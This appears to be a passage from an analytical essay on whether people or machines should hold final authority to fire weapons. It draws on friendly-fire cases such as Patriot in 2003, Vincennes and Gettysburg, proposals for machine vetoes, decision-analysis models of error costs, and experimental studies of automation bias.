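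The large number of friendly aircraft also made it harder to justify trusting Patriot without question. Suppose it recognised every enemy missile but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over Iraq in 2003, it would have raised nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles during the same number of flights, only about one alarm in 220 would have been false, and unquestioning trust would have made much more sense. The Defense Science Board did not use these figures, but it also said that the protocol suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for Iraq. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

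The Air Force's ban on firing without its approval, imposed after the second shootdown, went further. Under that rule, the battery crew that shot down the Tornado would have had to ask before firing. An Air Force controller with a wider view of the airspace might have recognised the aircraft, if the question and answer could have got through the battery's makeshift radio link in time.

### USS Vincennes: correct data that the crew misread

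On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system could automate much of an engagement, but people decided to fire.

The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied correct altitude data. The airliner was climbing normally after take-off, but the ship's crew reported that it was descending towards them. They took about four minutes to decide to fire, several times as long as the crew that shot down the Tornado had.

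Ding shows that the Aegis display made the operators' job harder, so this case is not simply the opposite of the Patriot cases, with a reliable machine and unreliable people. The display gave an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare readings taken at different times in the middle of a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with similar equipment. He had argued fiercely but unsuccessfully for an indicator of the rate of change.

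Aegis may also have confused the crew by changing the airliner's track number. In a reconstruction that Ding cites, the system merged its own track of the airliner, number 4474, with another ship's track of it, number 4131. It then assigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. A crew member who asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Aegis did not alert the crew that it had reassigned the number. Alternatively, someone may have misread the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude.

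The official inquiries put more weight on psychology, suggesting that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously fitted the evidence to it. Later researchers thought that too much information and awkward displays explained the errors better. These explanations are compatible, since expectations can have more influence when a display is ambiguous. The crew had little experience of using Aegis under stress, and government auditors had found the system's tests unrealistic because crews could often work out the direction, timing and type of the coming threat.

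### USS Gettysburg: two shots at returning jets

In December 2024 another American cruiser, Gettysburg, was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea as the carrier's jets returned from operations against the Houthis in Yemen. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s within about a minute. The first destroyed its target as or after both crew members ejected, and the second missed. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

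A year later, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) listed three contributing factors: too little training between Gettysburg and the rest of the group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake. Investigators found that the captain had a poor understanding of the situation and that the team in the ship's combat information centre could not help him regain a good one.

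Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* says that the cruiser had returned to the Red Sea only three days earlier and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. Calls to cease fire were either not heard or not followed. Task & Purpose reports that the investigation found the incident preventable, and that physical and psychological strain may have made it harder for the sailors on watch to understand what was happening.

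Equipment seems to have played a part too. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a Houthi drone and anti-ship missile attack that came earlier than the crew expected and put more stress on the sailors and their equipment. It reports that many problems, some of them systemic, contributed to the shootdown. The Navy's summary mentions no equipment faults, so it is a poor guide to how far bad data misled the crew and weak grounds for treating the shootdown as purely human error.

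The cease-fire calls matter most for the question of authority, because people outside the decision apparently saw that something was wrong and tried to stop it. Gettysburg's firing became hard to stop even without an automatic mode, because a crew that believes it is under attack can also disregard correction.

### Kuwait in 2026

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. A Kuwaiti fighter pilot reportedly shot them down after mistaking them for enemy aircraft. This is unconfirmed, as are the facts needed to explain the mistake: what the pilot saw, whether the identification equipment worked, and who, if anyone, gave permission to fire.

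New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compares the Kuwait losses with those of 2003 and 2024. It argues that the fog of war is a weak excuse when advanced militaries operate expensive technology. The earlier cases suggest almost the opposite, because the technology itself produced confusion through false tracks, silent transponders and changing track numbers. If a pilot did fire, the losses would be poor evidence about automatic weapons, although faulty information from a machine could still have contributed.

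### What the cases have in common

Kuwait is too uncertain to compare, but the other four cases can be set side by side.

| Case | Data | Time to decide | Training | Chance to stop the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Wrong label, no transponder reply, poor link to headquarters | About a minute | Complete, but not in spotting false alarms | Withhold approval |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track that a second battery seemed to confirm | Very short, as with any ballistic missile | Drills, and trust in the system | Keep launchers on standby, or abort in flight |
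| Vincennes, 1988 | Correct altitude, badly displayed | About four minutes | Little experience of Aegis under stress | Hold fire |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Confused picture of friendly aircraft, strained equipment | Short, during an attack | Too little with the rest of the group | Hold fire, or obey the cease-fire calls |

Neither more time nor good data reliably prevents the error. The Vincennes crew had about four minutes, and the right altitude was available to them throughout, yet they became more certain of something false. Poor preparation for ambiguous situations is the most consistent weakness, though investigators always look for gaps in training after an accident and nearly always find some.

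People had a formal chance to prevent every one of these shots. But only the shot at the F/A-18, once the launchers were ready, would have gone ahead if the crew had done nothing. Automatic mode therefore added a danger of its own, although the mistaken belief behind that shot was much like those behind the others.

A reason for doubt that does not depend on the system can help a person resist such a belief. Scharre recounts how a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American nuclear missiles in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such reason for doubt. On Gettysburg, some people did, but they could not get through to those who were firing.

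### Why there is no error rate for people or machines

These cases cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes. Even for Patriot in 2003, the error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. Two of its 11 engagements were wrong, or 18%. To measure the danger to friendly aircraft, the same two errors can be divided by 41,000 friendly flights, which gives about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board noted that with 60 batteries deployed, Patriot had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, and dividing by those would give a far lower rate still.

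The 18% figure is also very imprecise. Even if the engagements were independent trials under the same conditions, two errors in 11 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

The failure rate for people can't be calculated, because nobody records every time a crew looked at a doubtful track and rightly held fire. We know about the Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns because they were mistakes. People and automatic modes also face different targets, since crews use automatic mode mainly against ballistic missiles.

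It is also unclear which errors were human and which were the machine's. The Tornado shootdown could count as a human error, because an operator approved the shot, or as a machine error, because the computer supplied the wrong label and the crew had learned to trust it. The machine therefore caused either one or both of the two shootdowns in 2003, depending on how the Tornado is classed. The Vincennes shootdown could also be classed either way, depending on how much blame belongs to the display.

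Finally, a count of wrongful shootdowns leaves out cases where a system failed to fire when it should have. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, more than nine times as many people as Patriot's two wrongful shots killed in 2003. Army investigators blamed a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long.

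## Machines that stop a person from firing

A machine veto would let a weapon block an order to fire but not fire by itself. It might in principle have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, because Aegis had the correct altitude data. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because Patriot's own computer mislabeled the aircraft.

### Guns, bombs and rifles with a veto

A warship's gun can point at the ship's own superstructure. *Firing Equipment (General)*, a US Navy training text, describes the mechanical cutout that stops it from firing there. Turning the gun rotates a cam, a metal part whose raised areas correspond to the directions in which a shot would hit the ship. Raising or lowering the barrel moves a follower across the cam. When the follower reaches a raised area, the firing circuit opens, which prevents the gun from firing. The gun can still move freely, so the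 crew can keep tracking a target across the blocked zone.

The cutout checks only where the gun is pointing, and the ship's structure doesn't move, so few errors are possible. Guns have still hit their own ships, and *System Alignment*, another Navy training text, attributes these accidents to crews that cut the cams badly, misaligned them or neglected their maintenance. Neither text mentions a way for the gunner to bypass the cutout.

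Coded locks called permissive action links keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting them after American inspectors in the early 1960s found a foreign pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with US nuclear weapons, with one 18-year-old American sentry to stop him from taking off. On later models, too many wrong codes disable the weapon. Trying to wire around the lock makes the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilds it.

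These locks check whether the user has permission but don't check the target. They enforce a senior person's decision over a junior person's, and they work only if people keep the codes secure. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the code for a related control at its missile silos to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this.

SMASH, a rifle sight from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, blocks shots that would probably miss. The shooter marks a target with a button and holds down the trigger while a computer tracks the target through the sight. The rifle fires only when the barrel lines up for a hit. In *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army’s Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (Cox, 2020), a company representative says the shooter can fire without the lock at any time. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026), a sales brochure, advertises an instant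 switch to an ordinary sight. The British Army uses SMASH against small drones, and Janes, a defence publisher, reports an order of 500.

The sight checks whether a bullet will hit the target, not whether the target is lawful. Once the shooter has pulled the trigger, the computer picks the best moment to fire, which is why Smart Shooter promotes the sight for shooting a hostage-taker behind a human shield. Until the gun fires, the shooter still has to watch for anything that would make the shot wrong.

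### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used US Army funding to design a system that could veto a robot's attacks. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The system sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. It is mainly meant to restrain a robot that has proposed an attack by itself, but the design also covers a person who takes direct control.

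The governor works from two sets of rules, or constraints. Forbidding constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and include a ban on attacking hospitals. Obligating constraints come from the orders for the mission, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys in a certain area. The governor permits an attack only if it passes four checks:

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
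2. The attack violates no forbidding constraint.
3. At least one obligating constraint calls for the attack.
4. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected harm to civilians acceptable, given the target's importance.

If any check fails, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery inside its permitted area, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, based this scenario on a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. In another scenario, a convoy had stopped between a hospital and a crowded apartment building. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that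 spared both buildings but might have killed the people in a nearby taxi.

The simulations tested the logic using invented weapon data, and the drone was given the identity of everything on the ground. Arkin's group acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects mainly to this assumption, since the rules are useless until the machine has classified people correctly. That is difficult because civilians become lawful targets when they join the fighting, and soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender.

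### Overriding a refusal

In Arkin's design, permission to fire is either true or false, and a human override reverses it:

final permission = governor's setting XOR operator's override

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. This gives four cases.

| Governor's setting | Operator's choice | Result | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No override | The weapon stays blocked | Nothing |
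| Do not fire | Override | The weapon can fire | Get a second person's authorisation and accept each violation |
| Fire | No override | The weapon can fire | Nothing |
| Fire | Override | The weapon stays blocked | Cancel from the console, at once |

One person can stop an attack immediately, but two people must authorise an attack that the system has blocked. The system shows the operator each constraint that the attack would violate, with an explanation and any relevant expert opinion, and the operator must check off each constraint. The two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, then send separate coded authorisations. The system logs the override and notifies higher authorities and lawyers. It then warns of any remaining violation and requires a second pull of the trigger.

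Once someone overrides the robot, Arkin and colleagues treat it as an extension of the soldier, so the people who overrode it must accept all responsibility for what it does. They take the case for allowing overrides from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that leaders may break the laws of war only when catastrophe is imminent. But they add that it may be wise to leave out the override, so that the system can err only by not firing.

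Two keys and a list of violations suit a government with days to weigh a national emergency much better than a platoon with half a minute. The procedure would probably discourage casual overrides, but Arkin and colleagues had not yet shown this. In their test, an experimenter posed as a new user and planned two missions. The test confirmed that the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions, but it did not measure whether soldiers would obey the laws of war more often. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design.

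### Galliott and Scholz's weapon that aborts a strike

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much simpler veto than Arkin's governor, which has to judge whether an attack is right. They call it minimally-just AI. People choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon never selects one itself. It carries a detector for a short list of things the law protects: the Red Cross and similar symbols, known sites such as hospitals and schools, and people who are surrendering or otherwise out of the fight. If one of these appears unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon abandons the strike and follows a preset fail-safe.

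The weapon reacts only to protected objects that the planners did not already know about, so a commander who has decided that a marked building is a lawful target can still attack it. People can therefore override the weapon, but only before launch.

The case for letting a weapon block a person's decision to fire rests on how often people harm civilians by mistake. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Some followed a deliberate decision to accept the harm, but the vast majority came from human error. Attackers also hit hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen that had reported their locations and were on no-strike lists. A weapon that stored those locations could have blocked the attacks.

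The proposal works much like an Airbus flight limit, because a person starts the action and the computer blocks it only at a boundary. But an Airbus carries out as much of the manoeuvre as the limit allows, whereas a weapon's abort cancels the attack entirely. The proposal is also like automatic emergency braking, since both use sensors to detect something at the last moment that a person has missed.

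It also has the same timing problem as braking. Suppose a bomb travelling at 250 m/s detects a red cross and has to land 300 metres to one side. Turning at 3 g, it needs about 4.5 seconds, so it must detect the cross from about 1.1 km away. At that distance, a cross two metres wide spans only about ten pixels in an image 1,000 pixels wide that covers ten degrees. Disarming the warhead would take less time, but a few hundred kilograms of metal would still hit the building. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that stored locations would often be more useful than symbols, at least for hospitals that have not moved.

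Devitt and colleagues also point out that a coloured symbol may not stand out on an infrared sensor, which many military aircraft use. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes a marking that different kinds of sensor could read.

Devitt and colleagues show that a standard object detector can find red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. In trials by two companies, a detector also detected a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind their head, and two people with raised hands near a rifle. Devitt and colleagues give example images but no error rates, so the published trials show that detection is possible, but not that it is reliable enough for a weapon.

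### False symbols and fooled sensors

An enemy could paint a red cross on a tank to stop the weapon from firing at it. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the law of war already forbids, and that planners can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. The weapon reacts only to unexpected symbols, so it will ignore one that planners already know is false. Devitt and colleagues add that a good detector would also recognise the outline of a tank and flag the contradiction.

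These replies work well for a building that analysts have had days to study, but less well for a lorry painted that morning. A legal ban will not deter an army that already ignores the law, and false crosses would give it an easy defence against every weapon with the veto. Each one would also give soldiers a reason to distrust real crosses.

Attackers can also fool image recognition in ways that people don't notice. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling wear to stop signs, and a neural network read every one as a 45 mph speed limit. Another team tested similar signs on a detector, which has to find a sign in a scene before identifying it. The detector recognised the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz argue that the original experiment skipped the step of finding the sign because the researchers cropped the images by hand. They are right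 that a weapon would also have to find objects in a scene, but one detector's success against one set of marks is weak evidence that it would withstand new marks an enemy designed to fool it. They acknowledge that the question needs more research, and want nations to share code and images openly so that researchers can find weaknesses.

An enemy may instead blind the weapon's sensor. Galliott and Scholz answer that a hospital would not do this, so a target that attacks the sensor in self-defence does not need the veto's protection. But smoke or dust can also blind a sensor, and someone next door to the hospital may be jamming it. If the strike then goes ahead, the target loses that protection when the weapon has the least information about it, much as Air France 447 lost its stall protection when its airspeed readings failed.

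### When holding fire costs lives

A machine veto can also stop a lawful attack. Devitt and colleagues accept this, but they expect such errors to be infrequent unless someone causes them deliberately, which they want new laws to prohibit. They don't estimate how often the errors would happen, and the harm from each one varies greatly. An attacker whose weapon wrongly blocks a strike on an empty bridge can usually check the target and try again, but defenders may die if the weapon wrongly blocks a strike on a vehicle that is about to ram their checkpoint.

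People also make many of their worst mistakes in urgent situations. Devitt and colleagues report that most of the attacks on hospitals in Yemen came from targeting at short notice. American forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 while defending troops on the ground. If the veto applied only to planned strikes, it would avoid most of the danger to defenders but miss many of the errors it is meant to catch.

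An override does not remove this dilemma. Arkin's two-key procedure is probably too slow for troops under fire. A bypass as quick as the one on SMASH would be fast enough, but people who wrongly believe they are under attack would use it too, as the Vincennes crew very likely would have.

Starting with planned strikes still makes sense, because a refusal does the least harm there. It would also show how often the veto is wrong before anyone's life depends on overriding it.

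### Silence as approval

When a weapon that can block attacks doesn't block one, its operator may take this as a sign that the attack is lawful. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), a set of proposed rules for autonomous weapons, makes this inference part of the design. Under one rule, the human operator is invited to carry out an attack if it is found to be "not-forbidden".

Arkin's governor partly avoids the problem because it requires a positive reason to attack as well as the absence of a prohibition, but its approval could still make an operator less careful. Devitt and colleagues call their veto a safety net that "doesn't detract from anything that a human would do". That is true of the machine's logic, since the weapon still needs a human order, but they offer no experiment testing whether operators are as careful with the veto in place.

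Patriot gives some reason to doubt it, since its crews learned to accept the computer's labels without question. The risk may be greater with a veto that checks for very little. A detector that looks for red crosses will not prevent an attack on an unmarked clinic, and an operator who has seen it work several times may forget how few things it detects. Galliott and Scholz themselves warn that relying on a machine for difficult decisions can erode people's moral judgement, although their warning is about more complex systems.

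Designers can reduce the risk a little by not displaying a green light or the word "clear". The display could instead list what the weapon checked for and what it could not detect. Operators would still know that the weapon could have blocked the shot and did not.

### What a symbol cannot settle

The law also requires proportionality: the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Judging this is far harder than finding a red cross in an image. Galliott and Scholz agree, so their weapon leaves that judgment to the people who plan the strike. They argue that a more complex system would have more ways to make a fatal error.

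Arkin's prototype did attempt it, using a table that set the most collateral damage the governor would allow for each target. People rated the target's military importance from 1 to 5. The table allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Arkin's group called these values purely hypothetical. The program can apply such a table consistently, but people had already made the difficult judgements about how to rate the target and how many deaths count as "medium". Whether a machine should make those judgements, even if it could, is a separate moral question.

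Recognising surrender is harder for a machine than recognising a symbol but easier than judging proportionality. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) calls it a profound and little-studied problem for autonomous weapons. Raised hands, a dropped rifle or a wounded soldier lying still can all mean surrender. Devitt and colleagues suggest that a detector could follow the whole sequence of a person putting down a gun and raising their hands. They also suggest letting people surrender by radio beacon or text message, which might have saved Iraqi soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. Both ideas would help people who know a weapon is watching them and have time to respond.

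In the mistaken attacks that Devitt and colleagues describe, attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook the civilians for fighters. Most civilians wear no protective symbol, so even a perfect symbol detector would probably prevent only a small share of civilian deaths in such attacks.

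## Comparing the errors: a decision analysis of final authority

A decision analysis can show which error rates and consequences would justify giving final authority to a person or a machine, even though accident records do not show which makes more mistakes. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, applied this method to a decision that airline pilots have almost no time to make.

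### An engine failure near take-off speed

Every airliner take-off has a decision speed, called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. At or above V1, the pilot should take off on the remaining power and come back to land, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway. Van Es (2010), in *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, notes that pilots rarely abort above V1, but that doing so can result in a serious accident.

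The rule is simple but hard to apply in the time available. According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start closing the throttles. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers nearly 150 metres of runway in two seconds.

His probability model makes three assumptions:

- The sensor that detects engine failures sometimes gives a false alert.
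- The pilot may misread the situation. A blown tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and the pilot may be unable to say whether the alert is true or false.
- Wrong and late decisions have costs, which vary with the situation.

Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it just below V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the circumstances. The proof does not give the speed at which authority should pass to the computer, because that would depend on how often the sensor and the pilot are wrong.

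Inagaki also considered changing the display and leaving the pilot in charge. A modern cockpit shows the words "Engine failure", which mean "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret them. Showing "Go" or "Abort" instead would remove the need for interpretation. But in his experiments with Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between pilot and computer did.

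The alternative of letting the pilot decide when to hand over faces an objection that Inagaki cites from the researcher W. B. Rouse: people who most need help have the least attention to spare for asking for it. Laboratory work by Harris and colleagues supports this, finding that tired participants juggling several tasks were less likely to switch on the automation, even when they were supposed to.

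### Warning the driver or braking for them

Inagaki and Sheridan built a similar model for cars. The car's computer makes two judgements: whether the traffic ahead is dangerous, and whether the driver has failed to react. If it finds both, it either warns the driver or brakes. Assuming that the two judgements go wrong independently, the chances of preventing an accident are:

with a warning: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

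with braking: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

With invented values of 95%, 99% and 70%, the last being the chance that the driver responds, a warning prevents about 66% of the accidents and automatic braking about 94%. Braking can never prevent a smaller share than a warning, because it does not depend on the driver's response.

False interventions are equally likely in the braking and warning designs, but false braking does more harm than a false warning. The computer could make fewer of these errors by waiting for more data, but waiting is a bigger problem for a warning system because the driver also needs time to react.

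Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that letting the machine take over is "indispensable" for avoiding these accidents. Their formulas prove only that braking prevents more accidents than warning does. The model has no values for how often drivers are in danger or how bad each kind of error is, so it can't show whether that gain outweighs the harm from false braking.

### Expected loss

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, had already set out a criterion that includes those quantities. In a simple form, it is:

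expected loss = p·m·C(miss) + (1 − p)·f·C(false)

Here p is the chance that action is needed. The miss rate m is the share of cases needing action that receive none, and the false-action rate f is the share of cases not needing action that receive it. C is the loss from each error, and correct decisions cause no loss.

The machine should prevail if its expected loss is lower than the person's, which is the case when:

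p·C(miss)·[m(human) − m(machine)] > (1 − p)·C(false)·[f(machine) − f(human)]

The left side is the harm avoided through the machine's lower miss rate, and the right side is the harm from its extra false actions. A machine that is better on both counts should prevail however harmful each error is, but if it is better on only one, the decision depends on their relative harm. Suppose that action is needed in 1% of cases, that the person misses 20% of them and the machine 5%, and that the false-action rates are 2% for the person and 6% for the machine. The machine should then prevail only if a miss does more than about 26 times as much harm as a false action.

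Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) note that this analysis considered only the accuracy of decisions, and that Inagaki's model added time. As the available time shrinks, the person's miss rate rises towards 100% while the machine's hardly changes, so authority should shift to the computer close to V1.

### Combining a person and a machine

A designer can also combine the two. The following example uses invented error rates and assumes that the person and the machine err independently. The person has f = 0.02 and m = 0.20, and the machine has f = 0.01 and m = 0.05.

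If the human and the machine must agree, as with human consent or a machine veto, a false action requires both to be wrong, so f = 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. But either can prevent a necessary action, so m = 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.24. If either may act alone, as with a driver and automatic emergency braking, f = 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298 and m = 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01.

Under human veto, the result depends on how often the person uses the veto. If the person stops only 10% of the machine's false actions and none of its correct ones, f falls from 0.01 to 0.009 and m stays at 0.05.

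The table gives the expected loss when action is needed in 1% of cases and a miss costs 100 units.

| Arrangement | f | m | Loss if a false action costs 1 | Loss if a false action costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 2.18 |
| Machine alone | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Both must agree | 0.0002 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Either may act | 0.0298 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.96 |
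| Machine acts, person vetoes 10% of false actions | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Letting either the human or the machine act alone is the best arrangement when false actions do little harm, and the worst when they do as much harm as misses. Requiring both to agree is worst in the first case and best in the second. The weak veto is barely better than the machine alone.

Final authority matters only when the person and the machine disagree. Suppose the machine signals a threat and the person sees none. This happens in 19% of cases where action is needed (0.95 × 0.20) and in just under 1% of cases where it is not (0.01 × 0.98), so it is about 19 times as likely when the threat is real. If the chance of a real threat was 1% beforehand, this disagreement raises it to about 16%. Acting is then right if a miss does more than about five times as much harm as a false action.

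If the person reports a threat and the machine does not, the probability of a real threat rises only to about 2%, because this person raises more false alarms and this machine misses fewer threats. Acting is then right only if a miss is more than about 49 times as bad as acting needlessly.

At these error rates, neither the person nor the machine should be able to act alone if the cost ratio is below five. Between five and 49, the machine should prevail in every disagreement. Above 49, either should be able to act alone. For the person to prevail in every disagreement, their judgement would have to be more informative than the machine's, perhaps because they know about a returning aircraft that the sensors cannot identify.

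### When real threats are rare

Friendly flights far outnumbered missiles over Iraq in 2003, so even a low false-alarm rate was a problem for Patriot. An invented example with a similar imbalance shows how much a human approver could help. Suppose a system encounters 10 missiles and 40,000 friendly flights, detects 95% of the missiles and raises one false alarm per 10,000 friendly flights. If it fires at every alarm, it will average 9.5 correct shots and four wrong ones, so about 30% of its shots will be wrong.

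Detecting every missile would hardly change that share. Reducing it to 1% would require limiting false alarms to about one per 400,000 flights.

A person's independent approval could have the same effect. Someone who approved 80% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones would leave 7.6 correct shots and 0.08 wrong ones, so about 1% of the shots would be wrong. But 2.4 missiles would get through on average, compared with 0.5 under automatic fire. If the person stopped only 10% of the false alarms, about 27% of the shots would still be wrong.

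Automatic fire can be worthwhile even if 30% of its shots are wrong. Compared with never firing, it stops 9.5 missiles but loses four friendly aircraft, which is worthwhile if a missile getting through does more than about 0.4 times as much harm as losing an aircraft. Adding the careful approver saves nearly four aircraft but lets through 1.9 more missiles, which is worthwhile unless a missile does more than about twice as much harm as losing an aircraft.

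### When the person follows the machine

These calculations rely heavily on the assumption of independence. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses it as a baseline but notes that it may not hold in many real deployments. Independence can fail even when nobody is careless. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a machine's advice is worth less when it overlaps with what the person already knows, and a person who ignores the overlap counts the same evidence twice.

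Automation bias makes this worse because it makes the person's answer depend on the machine's. CSET distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. Errors of omission weaken arrangements in which either the person or the machine may act, and errors of commission weaken those in which both must agree.

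*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports striking evidence of errors of commission. In the first experiment, 135 people saw a quick series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then recalled how one image had been marked and decided whether to fire a missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they did not know that its responses were random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed, which is little better than guessing.

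The task gave people no way to check their answer and no feedback, so deferring to a second opinion was not unreasonable. Those who deferred had also been less confident from the start. An operator with a radio, a flight plan and a second display would have more evidence to judge by.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

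Those percentages understate the bias because they also count trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the percentages for trials with wrong advice, which were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for skill in the practice rounds, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove military training caused it.

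They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. They say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, yet their totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If they counted all those rounds, many participants who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, a task from their own work. The specialists did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI still improved the specialists' performance overall.

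Expertise seems to explain much of the gap between 58% and 7%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to be careful, and the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which effort also mattered. The 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

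People may also resist a machine's advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, no participant who received a robot's advice reported following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. But people cannot always tell what has influenced them, and someone who distrusts a robot's moral judgment may still trust its radar.

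We can roughly calculate how these results change the example above. When both must agree, f is the machine's false-action rate multiplied by the chance that the person approves a false alarm, which is 2% if the person judges independently. If a person who would have refused gives way 58% of the time, as in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, f rises from 0.0002 to about 0.006. The miss rate falls from 0.24 to 0.13, because the person also gives way when the machine is right. With a loss of 100 for either error, the expected loss rises from 0.26 to 0.71, compared with 1.04 for the machine alone, so more than half the benefit of requiring human consent is lost. If the person gives way only 8% of the time, which is close to the cadets' rate, the expected loss is 0.32 and most of the benefit remains.

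Restoring independence is difficult. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's can reduce overreliance. But participants in both target-identification experiments committed first, and many still switched to a wrong answer. Hiding the machine's answer also removes the benefit of seeing it when it is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing AI answers made people more accurate on questions the AI got right, with no meaningful gain on those it got wrong. Giving people smaller subtasks without showing them the AI's answers avoided this pattern, but left their accuracy close to what it was without help.

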